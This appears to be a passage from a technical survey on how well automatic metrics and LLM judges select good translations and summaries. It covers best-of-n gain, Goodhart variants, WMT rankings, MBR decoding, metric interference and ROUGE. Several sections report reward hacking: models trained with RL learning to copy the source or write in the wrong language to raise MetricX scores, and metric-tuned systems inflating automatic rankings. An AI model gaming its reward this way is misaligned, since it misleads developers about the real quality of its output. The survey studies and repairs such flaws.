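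A metric's error may change as the range of quality narrows, however. *Tangled up in BLEU* cites 2019 work on single sentences in which metrics distinguished among good translations better than among bad ones. A metric that compares words with a reference may make larger errors on poor translations, and restricting the pool to good ones would then reduce noise as well as differences in quality. The drop in correlation therefore has to be measured for each narrower pool.

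Landesberg did the reverse experiment, widening the range of answer quality. GPT-5 scored answers from several similar configurations of Llama models, and its pooled correlation with the reference scores was 0.47. Adding answers from a deliberately unhelpful configuration raised the correlation to 0.82. Excluding ties, GPT-5 correctly ordered 98.2% of the pairs with an unhelpful answer, but still only 67.6% of the pairs of similar answers.

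Range restriction affects within-input agreement too. WMT calculates this agreement from translations by twenty or so systems, some much weaker than others. One system's drafts of the same sentence are likely to be closer in quality, so a metric's published within-input correlation may overstate how well the metric will work for choosing among them.

### The expected gain from best-of-n selection

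Within-input correlation can be converted into an expected improvement. Suppose that quality and metric score are jointly normal among the outputs for one input, with correlation ρ. An output whose score is z standard deviations above average then has an expected quality ρz standard deviations above average. The highest of n scores lies on average a_n standard deviations above the mean, where a_n is the expected maximum of n independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The expected gain over choosing at random is therefore

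Gain = ρ × σ_h × a_n

where σ_h is now the spread of quality among the drafts for one input. The running example has ρ = 0.33 and σ_h = 0.35:

| Drafts (n) | a_n | Gain using the metric | Gain from perfect selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.29 | 0.88 |

A perfect metric would have a correlation of 1, so selecting with this metric achieves a fraction ρ of the possible gain, called the *recovery*, for any number of drafts. Generating more drafts raises the gain slowly. To double the gain from four drafts, the developer would need about thirty drafts or a metric with twice the within-input correlation.

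The formula also shows why the metric's own scores should not be used to report the improvement. The top-scoring draft of four beats the average draft by about 1.09 points on the metric but by only 0.12 points in quality, and the rest of its lead is scoring error in its favour.

Results for LLM judges fit the formula well, even though their scores are coarse and not normally distributed. Landesberg tested five judges on 500 prompts with four candidate answers each. GPT-5.2 had a within-input correlation of 0.70 and a recovery of 69.4%, while Gemini-2.5-flash had 0.27 and 23.8%. The largest discrepancy was for Claude Sonnet 4, with a correlation of 0.42 and a recovery of 47.7%. Five judges are a small sample, but the results suggest that ρ is a useful first estimate of recovery when n is small.

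### Ties and bounded scales

The formula assumes that one draft always has the highest score, but with coarse scores, drafts often tie for the highest. In one of Landesberg's illustrations, four answers have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If a judge gives all four the same top score, the expected quality of the developer's pick is 0.74, the average of the four.

Coarse scores also limit what extra drafts can add. Suppose a judge always passes the better half of all drafts and fails the rest. Its correlation with quality is 0.80, so the formula predicts a gain of 1.41σ_h from sixteen drafts. But the judge provides no way to choose among passing drafts, so the real gain is their average advantage, 0.80σ_h, whether there are sixteen drafts or a hundred.

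### Heavy-tailed error

A distribution is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve, and light-tailed otherwise. Normally distributed errors are light-tailed, so they are rarely very large. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the tail of the error can determine whether selection improves quality. In its model, the score is quality plus an independent error, and the selector accepts only outputs that score above a threshold t. If the error is light-tailed and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of accepted outputs grows without limit as t rises. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality, their average quality falls back to the average for all outputs.

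An output can get a very high score because of exceptional quality, a huge error in the metric, or a mixture of both. If the metric's error is heavy-tailed, a huge error alone is by far the most likely explanation, and that error carries no information about quality.

Even a rare fault in a metric can make selection worse as the number of drafts grows. Suppose a metric behaves normally on 99% of drafts, but on a random 1% it adds so many points that the affected draft always wins. With four drafts, the fault determines the choice about 4% of the time and barely reduces the gain from selection. With a hundred drafts, it determines 63% of choices, and the expected gain is lower than with four. With five hundred, the gain almost disappears. A validation study with only a few drafts per input would not reveal this problem.

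In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) found that when errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than quality, the correlation between score and quality becomes negative among the very highest scores. With normally distributed errors, they found only a weak effect.

Kwa and colleagues extended their analysis to training. Developers who train a model on a reward usually penalise its KL divergence, a measure of how far the probabilities of its outputs have moved from those of the original model. This penalty may not help if the error is heavy-tailed. The model can raise its average reward arbitrarily high by producing a few outputs with enormous scores slightly more often, with hardly any change in the divergence or the quality.

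Kwa and colleagues looked for such errors in two small open reward models. Scores from one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, on 16,000 responses by a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed, and a search for token sequences with extreme scores found no scores large enough to cause the catastrophe. This suggests that errors are light-tailed, at least in those models, though the search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences. A bounded scale rules out the extreme case but makes ties at the top more likely.

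### Error that depends on the output

The formula also requires quality to rise with the score at a constant rate. This condition can fail even when errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which outputs of middling quality get very noisy scores, while better and worse outputs get exact ones. Extremely high scores then come almost entirely from middling outputs with large positive errors, so raising the threshold eventually stops improving the quality of the selected outputs.

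They think this kind of dependence explains why earlier experiments found that optimising small reward models eventually lowered quality, even though their theorems predict no harm from optimising a reward with light-tailed, independent errors. Outputs with large errors may share features that people dislike, and a model can learn to produce those features in training. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) treats the problem formally without assuming independence.

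### Types of Goodhart's law

These failures are forms of Goodhart's law, usually quoted as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms.

*Regressional* Goodhart is the selection of noise along with quality. Their model is the one in the running example, a score equal to the goal plus normal noise. This selection of noise is unavoidable with any imperfect metric, but in this model it only makes the gain smaller than the score suggests. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest form to beat, because a developer can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much to discount a high score. In the running example, each draft's lead over the average should shrink to about 11% of its size. This corrects the forecast but leaves the drafts in the same order, so the choice does not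 improve. Independent heavy-tailed error also fits this definition, but its effect is much worse than that of normal noise.

In *extremal* Goodhart, selection reaches scores where the metric's usual relationship with quality no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limit. A metric might likewise track quality well across ordinary drafts but poorly among the few highest-scoring out of a thousand. *Embedded Agency* compares this to extrapolating beyond the data and describes it as harder to anticipate, because the metric's behaviour at ordinary scores gives little warning.

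*Causal* Goodhart arises when someone changes a feature that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. Informative answers tend to be long, so a metric may reward length, but a developer who instructs a model to write longer answers won't necessarily make them more informative. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses length as an example even where the developer only selects among existing answers. Manheim and Garrabrant would class that case as regressional or extremal, because selection alone doesn't change how the answers are written. The disagreement matters little in practice for best-of-n selection, since Gao, Schulman and Hilton expect the two mechanisms to look alike in their experiments.

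*Adversarial* Goodhart requires another party with its own goals, such as a team that tunes its system to a competition's metric or a model that actively manipulates its reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left this form out because the models of 2022 were too weak for such strategies, and it warned that its measurements might not apply to more capable models.

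## Selecting and training translations with a quality metric

Machine translation shows how much these problems matter in practice. Every year WMT collects human grades for the output of dozens of translation systems. Many of the competing teams select translations or train their systems with the kinds of metric that WMT evaluates, so the human grades can show whether using the metric improved the translations.

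### Rankings of systems and segments at WMT

In 2025 Lavie and colleagues compared 48 automatic scorers, from string-matching metrics to LLM judges, on translations from about twenty systems per language pair. For the 14 language pairs with a human reference, they used soft pairwise accuracy (SPA) to measure agreement on systems. For segments they used accuracy with calibrated ties, comparing only translations of the same source. GPT-4.1 scored 0.849 on systems and 0.489 on segments, but these scores can't be compared directly because the two measures have different scales.

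The ranks are more informative. Scorers shared a rank when significance tests found no difference between them, which gave 20 ranks at the system level and 38 at the segment level.

| Scorer | Uses a human reference | Rank on systems (of 20) | Rank on segments (of 38) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No | 1 | 18 |
| TASER-Ref (prompts o3) | Yes | 1 | 5 |
| TASER-No-Ref (prompts o3) | No | 2 | 16 |
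| Claude 4 | No | 2 | 31 |
| GEMBA-v2 (prompts GPT-4.1 mini) | No | 3 | 9 |
| YiSi-1 (compares word embeddings) | Yes | 4 | 1 |
| chrF (counts shared character sequences) | Yes | 4 | 2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | No | 7 | 38 |
| COMET22 (trained on human scores) | Yes | 9 | 8 |
| Sentinel that sees only the translation | No | 16 | 17 |
| Sentinel that sees only the source | No | 19 | 37 |

In the segment-level ranking, GPT-4.1 placed just below a sentinel metric that is not given the source text, and Llama 4 Maverick placed below one that is not given the translation. A developer who chose a judge by its system-level rank would have picked Claude 4 over GEMBA-v2, even though GEMBA-v2 ranked 22 places higher at the segment level.

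Access to a human reference explains part of the reversal. ChrF and YiSi-1 measure similarity to the reference, while the general-purpose LLM judges graded without one. TASER was submitted both with and without the reference, and using it raised TASER from 16th to 5th on segments but only from 2nd to 1st on systems. A new sentence has no human reference, so chrF's second place is of little help in choosing among draft translations of it. GPT-4.1's gap between the two rankings was much smaller on the two language pairs without references, where it came second on systems and fourth on segments.

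String-based metrics had not led at the segment level in other recent years. Lavie and colleagues suggest several causes but tested none of them. The organisers had chosen source texts for their difficulty and used longer, paragraph-like segments, which left fewer segments per language pair. They had also included more languages, with a wider range of translation quality. Replacing SPA with plain pairwise accuracy hardly changed the system results, so the choice of system-level measure was not the cause. Tie calibration may have contributed, since it can penalise coarse scores like those of many LLM judges.

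The choice of inputs may also have helped chrF. The translations came from the competition described in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025). To save effort, the organisers had people grade only the half of the inputs whose translations differed most from each other, as measured by chrF.

A metric with a good segment rank could also miss the worst failures. Some systems translated English into Serbian in Latin script when the task required Cyrillic. Lavie and colleagues gave each scorer its best possible threshold for flagging translations that people had graded below 10 out of 100. They measured this with F1, which combines the share of bad translations found with the share of flags that were correct. On English–Serbian, a second human annotator reached 86%, GPT-4.1 reached 74%, and chrF reached only 17%.

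Kocmi and colleagues also found that metrics often rate the same translation differently. They scored every system's translation of each paragraph with five metrics and, for each metric, sorted the translations into ten bands from worst to best. Correlations between the metrics were mostly positive, but in 24% of cases the same translation fell at least six bands apart on two metrics. The choice of metric could therefore easily change which translation a developer keeps.

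LLM judges did much better in 2026, when WMT used PDP to measure agreement on segments. Tencent's Hunyuan team (2026), in *Hy-MT3*, lists WMT's results for eight translation directions, including these:

| Scorer | Uses a human reference | Segments (PDP) | Systems (SPA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | No | 0.736 | 0.924 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 0.735 | 0.920 |
| COMET22 | Yes | 0.610 | 0.862 |
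| chrF | Yes | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| GEMBA-poly (prompts Llama 3.3 70B) | No | 0.510 | 0.884 |
| COMETKiwi22 (trained on human scores) | No | 0.426 | 0.724 |

The best LLM judges now led on both measures without using a reference. This gives much stronger support than the 2025 results did for selection by LLM judges, as in Wu and colleagues' 2026 entry. It is unclear how much of the change came from better judges, because the segment-level measure and the set of languages also changed. System-level agreement also still predicted segment-level agreement poorly. For example, GEMBA-poly was within 0.006 of chrF at the system level but 0.091 behind it at the segment level.

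An automatic judge can match a typical human annotator and still put about two in five pairs of translations in the wrong order. The Hunyuan team tested its own LLM-based evaluator, TransRubric, on 217 texts with three translations each. Ten professional annotators graded all the translations, and experts revised and averaged the grades to produce a gold standard. TransRubric ordered 59.9% of the 651 pairs as the gold standard did. The annotators averaged 54.7%, and the best reached 61.3%, even though their own grades had gone into the gold standard.

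Some developers now train metrics specifically for this comparison. In *PEAR*, Proietti, Grundkiewicz and Post (2026) present metrics that take a source text and two translations and predict which translation is better and by how much. They trained the metrics on differences between human scores, so the difficulty of the source cancels out. An extra training term encourages the prediction to change sign when the two translations are swapped.

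### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

*Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding* makes metrics such as chrF and COMET usable for choosing among drafts, by treating the system's other drafts as references. It has four steps:

1. The translation model generates n different drafts by random sampling.
2. The metric scores each draft against every other draft, as if the other draft were a human reference.
3. A program averages each draft's scores.
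4. The system outputs the draft with the highest average.

If m(y, y′) is the metric's score for draft y with draft y′ as the reference, the average is

Score(y) = 1/(n − 1) × Σ m(y, y′), over all other drafts y′

Suppose a model produces four English drafts of a German sentence about a rescheduled appointment, and the metric gives them these made-up scores:

| Draft | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against D | Average |
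|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: The appointment was moved to Friday. | – | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| B: The appointment has been moved to Friday. | 0.95 | – | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| C: The meeting was postponed to Friday. | 0.80 | 0.80 | – | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| D: The appointment was cancelled on Friday. | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 | – | 0.55 |

The system outputs A, the draft most similar to the rest. It rejects D because no other draft mentions a cancellation. If most of the drafts had contained that mistake, the system would probably have chosen one of them.

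"Bayes risk" is the statistical term for expected loss. The drafts are a sample of translations that are reasonably probable under the model, so a draft's average score estimates its expected score against a reference drawn from the same distribution. The draft with the highest expected score has the lowest expected loss.

The method takes a lot of compute because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of drafts. Twenty drafts need 380 comparisons. An alternative that takes less compute is reranking by *quality estimation* (QE), in which a metric that needs no reference, such as COMETKiwi, scores each draft once.

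Averaging makes MBR decoding less sensitive to an odd draft among the references. But if the metric favours a certain feature of the draft being scored, such as its style, averaging does not remove that bias, because the draft has that feature in every comparison.

### Human evaluations of selected translations

People have generally preferred translations chosen this way. *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) cites four studies from 2022 and 2023 in which human judges favoured decoding guided by quality metrics over ordinary methods. One of them, *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (Freitag, Grangier and colleagues, 2022), used the learned metric BLEURT for MBR decoding. Human evaluators rated the resulting translations significantly better than those from beam search, the usual way to search for a high-probability translation. The MBR translations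 scored lower on BLEU than the beam search ones, and the translation model had given them much lower probabilities.

Competition results are also encouraging. Eleven teams in WMT's 2025 competition reported using MBR decoding. One of their systems, Algharb, ranked first outright in the human evaluation for English–Chinese, with a model of only 14 billion parameters. Its developers had also fine-tuned the model and used QE, so the ranking doesn't show how much MBR decoding contributed.

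These successes are compatible with metrics agreeing only modestly with human ratings of single segments. COMET's within-input correlation on Chinese–English is 0.364. By the formula for best-of-n selection, using COMET to choose among twenty drafts would give an average gain of about 0.68 standard deviations, assuming its errors are well behaved. Perfect selection would give 1.87, but the smaller gain is still large enough for people to notice.

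### Metric interference

Selecting translations with a metric can improve translation quality but still make that metric's scores misleading. Pombal and colleagues call it *metric interference* when a developer uses a metric to produce translations and then evaluates them with the same metric or a related one.

To measure the effect, they had the translation model Tower-v2-7B write twenty drafts per segment and applied MBR decoding with four different metrics. The baseline was greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token. These are the average scores for English–Chinese:

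| Method | chrF | BLEU | COMET | BLEURT | COMETKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 43.23 | 44.46 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 |
| MBR with COMET | 39.75 | 40.21 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 38.91 | 39.14 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 |
| MBR with chrF | 43.45 | 43.97 | 87.15 | 72.78 | 81.16 |
| MBR with BLEU | 42.99 | 44.34 | 87.17 | 72.79 | 81.08 |

Selecting translations with COMET raised the COMET score by 1.16 points but lowered chrF by 3.48. Pombal and colleagues cite earlier research indicating that when one ordinary system leads another by that much on COMET, people prefer the higher-scoring system more than 90% of the time. They consider that figure too high when the translations were selected with COMET.

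The fall in chrF doesn't prove that the translations got worse, because a good translation may use different words from the reference. Freitag, Grangier and colleagues had found that people preferred selected translations that had lower BLEU scores. Pombal and colleagues therefore looked at individual segments and compared the effect of COMET selection with the effect of switching to the 70-billion-parameter version of Tower, an improvement that didn't involve a metric.

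With the larger model, COMET and chrF moved in the same direction on more than 70% of segments. With COMET selection, they did so on about 63%, and on roughly a third of segments COMET rose while chrF fell. Even where chrF stayed the same, COMET rose by almost two points on average. Selection raised COMET's scores relative to chrF's in a way that a better model did not.

A comparison with human scores showed a similar distortion. On WMT's 2024 English–Chinese data, Pombal and colleagues examined GPT-4, which people had rated best, and a version of Tower that used COMET for MBR decoding. They compared each system's lead over four others in COMET points with its lead in human scores, and found that COMET overstated Tower's advantage. In that year's competition, the same version of Tower ranked first in every language pair on automatic metrics, but not in human evaluation.

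Evaluating with a different metric offers only partial protection. When translations were selected with BLEURT, the relationship between COMET and chrF shifted in the same direction as before, though less strongly. BLEURT and COMET scores correlate at 0.75 on individual segments, and most learned metrics have similar designs and training data. A translation that scores too high on BLEURT because of a weakness in the metric may therefore score too high on COMET as well.

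LLM judges are vulnerable too. On Chinese–English, MBR decoding with Prometheus 2 as the judge raised the average Prometheus 2 grade from 3.54 to 4.06, but COMET fell from 81.58 to 80.78 and chrF from 49.80 to 46.99. *Hy-MT3* contains a possible example from 2026. TransRubric averages the grades of two models, one of which is DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The translation system with the highest overall TransRubric score was also DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, using extended reasoning. A GEMBA judge based on a different model ranked it fourth, though only 0.57 points behind the leader.

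### Correcting the scores

Pombal and colleagues propose a correction called MintAdjust, which estimates what COMET's score would have been without interference. They first collect translations that no metric helped to select, and score them with COMET and several other metrics. They then train a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict COMET's score from the others. For translations chosen with COMET, the prediction replaces the actual score. If COMET's score is high but the others are not, the adjusted score is lower. The method needs no human grades, but some bias remains whenever the other metrics share COMET's weaknesses.

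They tested the correction on eleven language pairs from 2024, using only pairs of systems that included the version of Tower tuned with COMET. Across all these system pairs, the correction made almost no difference, with an SPA of 0.8278 compared with 0.8277 for unadjusted COMET. COMET did worse when Tower was compared with only a few of the best competitors, and there the correction raised SPA from 0.6775 to 0.6846. Replacing COMET with another single metric lowered SPA across all system pairs, to 0.8219 with MetricX, 0.8199 with XCOMET and 0.5958 with chrF.

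A variant that learned from every other system's translations and used only reference-based metrics reached 0.8656. This is more promising, but it was the best of 18 combinations on the same test data, so a developer would probably get a weaker result on new data. For now, the correction is too weak to replace human grades.

### Training on a metric's judgements

Interference can also arise in training, where the metric influences the model itself. Its mildest form is data filtering. Pombal and colleagues trained two-billion-parameter Gemma models on 80,000 examples from a pool of ten million, chosen at random or by one of three QE metrics. Filtering with COMETKiwi improved every score over random choice, including chrF (from 24.36 to 26.57) and BLEU (from 21.70 to 26.16). Agreement between such different metrics suggests the improvement was real. But each filtering metric gave its highest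 score to the model trained on its own selection, so these scores could not be used to determine which filter was best.

Training directly on a metric's preferences can also improve translations. The *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation* include Direct Quality Optimization, a method that trains a translation model on preference pairs labelled by a quality estimation (QE) model. Training on some of a multilingual model's languages improved its translations in all of them, and human evaluation confirmed the gains.

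The translation model Shy-hunyuan-MT shows how far automatic scores can overstate the benefits. Its developers trained the seven-billion-parameter model with rewards from XCOMET and an LLM judge, then entered it in WMT's 2025 competition. WMT's automatic ranking averaged rescaled scores from three trained metrics (XCOMET, MetricX and COMETKiwi) and two LLM judges (GPT-4.1 and Command A, both using a GEMBA prompt). The model had therefore been trained on one of the ranking's five scorers and on a judge similar to two others.

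Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking in every language pair except one, but human evaluators rated it considerably below the best systems. Its best human ranking was a tie for first to third place, on English–Korean, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top group in 14 pairs.

The organisers, Kocmi and colleagues, warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) that automatic evaluation might favour systems that used QE reranking or MBR decoding. They had included the LLM judges partly to reduce that bias, but some teams had used the same GEMBA method as a training reward. Averaging five scores did little to reduce the bias when a system had trained on several of them or on closely related metrics.

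Human evaluation placed Shy-hunyuan-MT in the top group in ten language pairs, more than any other system in its class, which was limited to openly available models of up to 20 billion parameters. These results don't suggest that training on metrics had ruined the model. Most likely, the metrics overestimated the quality of a good system. The competition did not include a version trained without the rewards, so it is unknown how much they contributed to that quality.

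Systems like this can also make a metric look worse at ranking systems. Lavie and colleagues recalculated their 2025 system-level results after removing every translation system that might have trained on metrics, which left mainly general-purpose LLMs and public translation services:

| Scorer | SPA with all systems | SPA without metric-tuned systems |
|---|---|---|
| COMET22 | 0.709 | 0.770 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.711 | 0.756 |
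| Sentinel that sees only the translation | 0.572 | 0.684 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.786 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.840 |

chrF and GPT-4.1 did not improve, so the other metrics probably did not improve just because the remaining systems were easier to rank. The translation-only sentinel improved most, although it is unlikely that any team used it as a reward. It shares COMET22's underlying language model and was trained on similar data, so its improvement fits Pombal and colleagues' finding that interference spreads to related metrics. The improvement also suggests that training had taught some systems to produce text that scores well on these metrics whether or not it matches the source.

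### Reinforcement learning and the gaps in a metric

Selection can exploit a metric's weakness only if one of the drafts happens to contain a fault that the metric scores too highly. Reinforcement learning rewards such drafts repeatedly, so a rare fault can become common in the model's translations.

Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Mending the Holes* using MetricX, whose scores run from −25 to 0 and imitate the MQM scheme, which usually deducts five points for a major error. In their examples, the task was to translate an English sentence about gymnastics into Chinese. A Korean translation scored −2.36, an English paraphrase scored −3.08, and a Chinese translation with an invented clause about athletes not having to worry about safety scored −2.05. MetricX thus penalised each of these failures less than MQM usually penalises one major error.

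When Liu and colleagues trained models on such scores alone, the models learned to exploit these gaps in some languages. Some models repeated the source sentence, which a QE metric can score as perfect because the copy means the same thing as the source.

An ordinary validation study could miss this problem. Kocmi and colleagues tested COMETKiwi on copied text because they feared that copying would inflate scores in their ranking. Copied source texts averaged 0.23, compared with 0.55 for human references, and partly copied translations scored lower the more they copied. These averages eased that concern for the 2025 ranking, but they don't cover MetricX, and even for COMETKiwi they could hide a few language pairs in which copying raises the score.

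Liu and colleagues repaired the reward with two additional checks. The first identifies the language of the translation and gives the minimum reward of −25 if it is wrong. Otherwise,

Reward = MetricX score + 20 × word-alignment score

To calculate the word-alignment score, a program uses a multilingual language model to match words in the source with words of similar meaning in the translation. Precision is the number of matches divided by the length of the translation, so it falls when the model adds material. Recall is the number of matches divided by the length of the source, so it falls when the model leaves something out. The score is the harmonic mean of the two:

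Word-alignment score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The word-alignment check introduced another loophole, because source words copied into the translation match perfectly. The team therefore masks passages in the wrong language before calculating the score. The check's weight of 20 makes it almost as influential as MetricX.

During training, the model generates eight translations of each sentence. The algorithm makes a translation more likely if its reward is above the average for the eight, and less likely if it is below. As in best-of-n selection, only differences in reward between translations of the same sentence matter.

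The repaired reward improved all three models the team trained. For LLaMAX3-8B, the average XCOMET score over 1,414 translation directions rose from 64.97 to 71.34, with wrong-language translations given the minimum score. Its spBLEU, a version of BLEU for many languages, rose from 17.27 to 19.49, which is more convincing evidence because XCOMET is closely related to the reward. The average grade from Gemini 3 Flash, an LLM judge that could see human references, rose from 57.25 to 67.03.

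The gains were less clear where a model already translated well. For translation into English, Qwen3-8B's XCOMET and MetricX scores improved, but its spBLEU fell from 29.22 to 28.59. As with MBR decoding, the model may have produced good translations worded differently from the references, or it may have learned to raise its metric scores without translating better. Automatic scores aren't enough to tell which.

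Liu and colleagues also used the repaired reward for selection. They sampled 32 translations per sentence from LLaMAX3-8B, kept the one with the highest reward, and fine-tuned the model on the selected translations. This raised spBLEU to 18.82 and XCOMET to 67.27, which are about 70% and 36% of the respective improvements from reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning's advantage over selection was therefore larger on XCOMET, which is related to the reward, than on spBLEU, which measures word overlap with human translations.

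## Rewarding summaries for word overlap

In the late 2010s, developers trained summarisation models on ROUGE, a much cruder metric than MetricX. Few would choose it as a reward today, but researchers studied it unusually thoroughly. They checked how well it agreed with human judgments of whole systems and of single summaries, and had people judge the results of training on it and of selecting outputs with it.

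### How ROUGE scores a summary

ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 are the shares of a reference's single words and two-word sequences that a summary also contains. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Later papers often report an F1 version, which also lowers the score when a summary contains words that the reference lacks:

ROUGE F1 = 2 × matches / (n-grams in the summary + n-grams in the reference)

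Suppose the reference for a news story is "The bank sued the contractor over the delay." Two summaries get these scores:

| Summary | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contractor sued the bank over the delay. | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| The bank took its builder to court because work finished late. | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.21 |

The first summary reverses the parties in the lawsuit, but it uses the same eight words as the reference, so its ROUGE-1 score is perfect. The second is correct, but only "the" and "bank" match, so its score is 2 × 2 / (11 + 8) = 0.21. All three measures score the false summary higher, so a developer who selected by score would keep it.

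The reference may also be poor. Much of the research uses the CNN/DailyMail dataset, where each article's only reference summary is the highlights that the news site published with it. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, had people rate these references on a seven-point scale. The references averaged 5.54, while copying the first three sentences of the article averaged 6.23. Much of that gap came from length, but the copied sentences still scored slightly higher after the researchers adjusted for it. The researchers also examined 20 cases in which people had strongly preferred the copied sentences. The reference left out a key point in 13 of them and included information that was not in the article in 10. Oliva and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which replacing the references with summaries by freelance writers improved ROUGE-L's correlation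 with human ratings of faithfulness.

### Agreement on systems and on single summaries

For years, researchers validated summarisation metrics on human grades from the Text Analysis Conference (TAC), which took over DUC's yearly comparison of systems. *Studying Summarization Evaluation Metrics in the Appropriate Scoring Range* (Peyrard, 2019) reports how well metrics ranked summaries of the same input in the 2008 and 2009 data. ROUGE-2 had a Kendall's τ of 0.39 with overall human ratings and 0.45 with a measure of how much important content a summary covered. Without ties, a τ of 0.39 would mean that ROUGE-2 put about 70% of summary pairs in the same order as the human ratings.

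*Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* (Bhandari, Gour and colleagues, 2020) tested whether conclusions from TAC still held for newer systems. The team collected summaries of 100 CNN/DailyMail articles from 25 systems, 11 of them extractive (they copied sentences from the article) and 14 abstractive (they could write new ones). The team split each reference into short facts, about ten on average, and four crowd workers marked which facts each system's summary contained. For example, the reference for a report on a Bayern Munich match yielded 13 facts, and one system's summary contained seven of them. This procedure favours ROUGE. The human score and ROUGE both depend on the same reference, and the team used the recall version of ROUGE, so neither score penalised a summary for adding something false.

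On the 2008 TAC data, the metrics agreed with people much better on systems than on single summaries, as earlier studies had found. But for extractive systems in the newer data, most metrics did better on single summaries than on systems. The most extreme case was MoverScore, which compares the meanings of words using a language model's representations. Its correlation with human scores was 0.05 across extractive systems but 0.74 across summaries of the same article.

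This can happen when systems have similar averages. The metric may reliably give higher scores to summaries that include the right sentences, while small biases towards particular systems put their averages in the wrong order. A developer who looked only at the system-level result would have decided against using MoverScore to choose among extractive summaries, even though it agreed well with people on that task. System-level agreement can therefore understate as well as overstate how well a metric selects individual summaries.

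Results also varied by dataset. MoverScore was among the best metrics on TAC, but ROUGE-2 did best on the new abstractive summaries. On the 2009 TAC data, ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L correlated negatively with human scores on individual summaries, although Peyrard's average for ROUGE-L over both years was positive. The two studies used different correlation coefficients, which may explain some of the conflict.

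### Strong systems and similar summaries

Bhandari and colleagues also dropped the weaker systems step by step and recalculated the system-level correlations among those that remained. On the 2008 TAC data, and on the newer data with both types of system mixed, these fell and eventually became negative. But ROUGE-2 remained highly correlated with human scores among the best abstractive systems, however few the team kept. They ran no significance tests here because there were so few systems.

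Peyrard tested whether metrics agree about summaries that are better than any in the TAC data. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters candidates and keeps the best, generated high-scoring summaries for each of five metrics. It produced 160,523 summaries, about 1,763 per topic. Peyrard kept the ones that beat LexRank, a standard baseline, on at least one metric, about 102 per topic. The τ between ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L was 0.53 on the original TAC summaries but −0.19 on the selected high-scoring ones, where a summary that scored higher on one metric tended to score lower on the other.

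The selection rule probably explains part of this drop. It removed every summary that failed to beat LexRank on any metric, and those were the summaries that all five metrics agreed were weak. A follow-up by Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020), *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range*, supports a different explanation from Peyrard's. It divided the range of scores for each document into three equal parts. These are the values of τ between ROUGE-2 and BERTScore, another metric that compares word representations:

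| Summaries compared | TAC | CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|
| Whole range | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Lowest third | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Middle third | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Highest third | 0.33 | 0.36 |

The metrics disagreed about as much on poor summaries as on good ones. The narrow range reduced their agreement, just as range restriction reduces agreement with people. The follow-up also repeated Peyrard's test of how often all metrics agreed that one summary improved on another. That share fell as the starting summary got better, but it fell in the same way when the team replaced every metric's scores with random numbers.

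The correction broadens the problem for selection, because two metrics may often choose different drafts whether a good or a bad model wrote them.

### Uncertain correlations and close pairs

Even the system-level correlations were less certain than they looked. In *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021) calculated confidence intervals by bootstrapping, or repeatedly sampling the data with replacement and recalculating the correlation. To compare several ways of drawing the samples, they used each one to calculate an interval from half of the systems and inputs, then checked whether it contained the correlation in the other half.

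They ran this check on TAC data, on Bhandari and colleagues' data, and on SummEval, a dataset in which people rated the relevance of summaries by 16 systems for 100 CNN/DailyMail articles. On SummEval, nominal 95% intervals contained the held-out system-level correlation only 70% of the time when the samples varied the inputs but kept the same systems, and 98% of the time when they varied both. A validation study that doesn't account for the choice of systems can therefore overstate how precise its results are.

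The same team's next paper, *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022), shows how wide the intervals can be. On SummEval, the 95% interval for ROUGE-2's system-level τ ran from −0.09 to 0.84, which is consistent with ROUGE-2 being anything from useless to excellent at ranking systems. The intervals were 51% narrower on SummEval and 16% narrower on Bhandari and colleagues' data when the team averaged each system's metric scores over all 11,490 test articles instead of the 100 that people had judged. The human rankings still rested on 100 articles and remained unstable.

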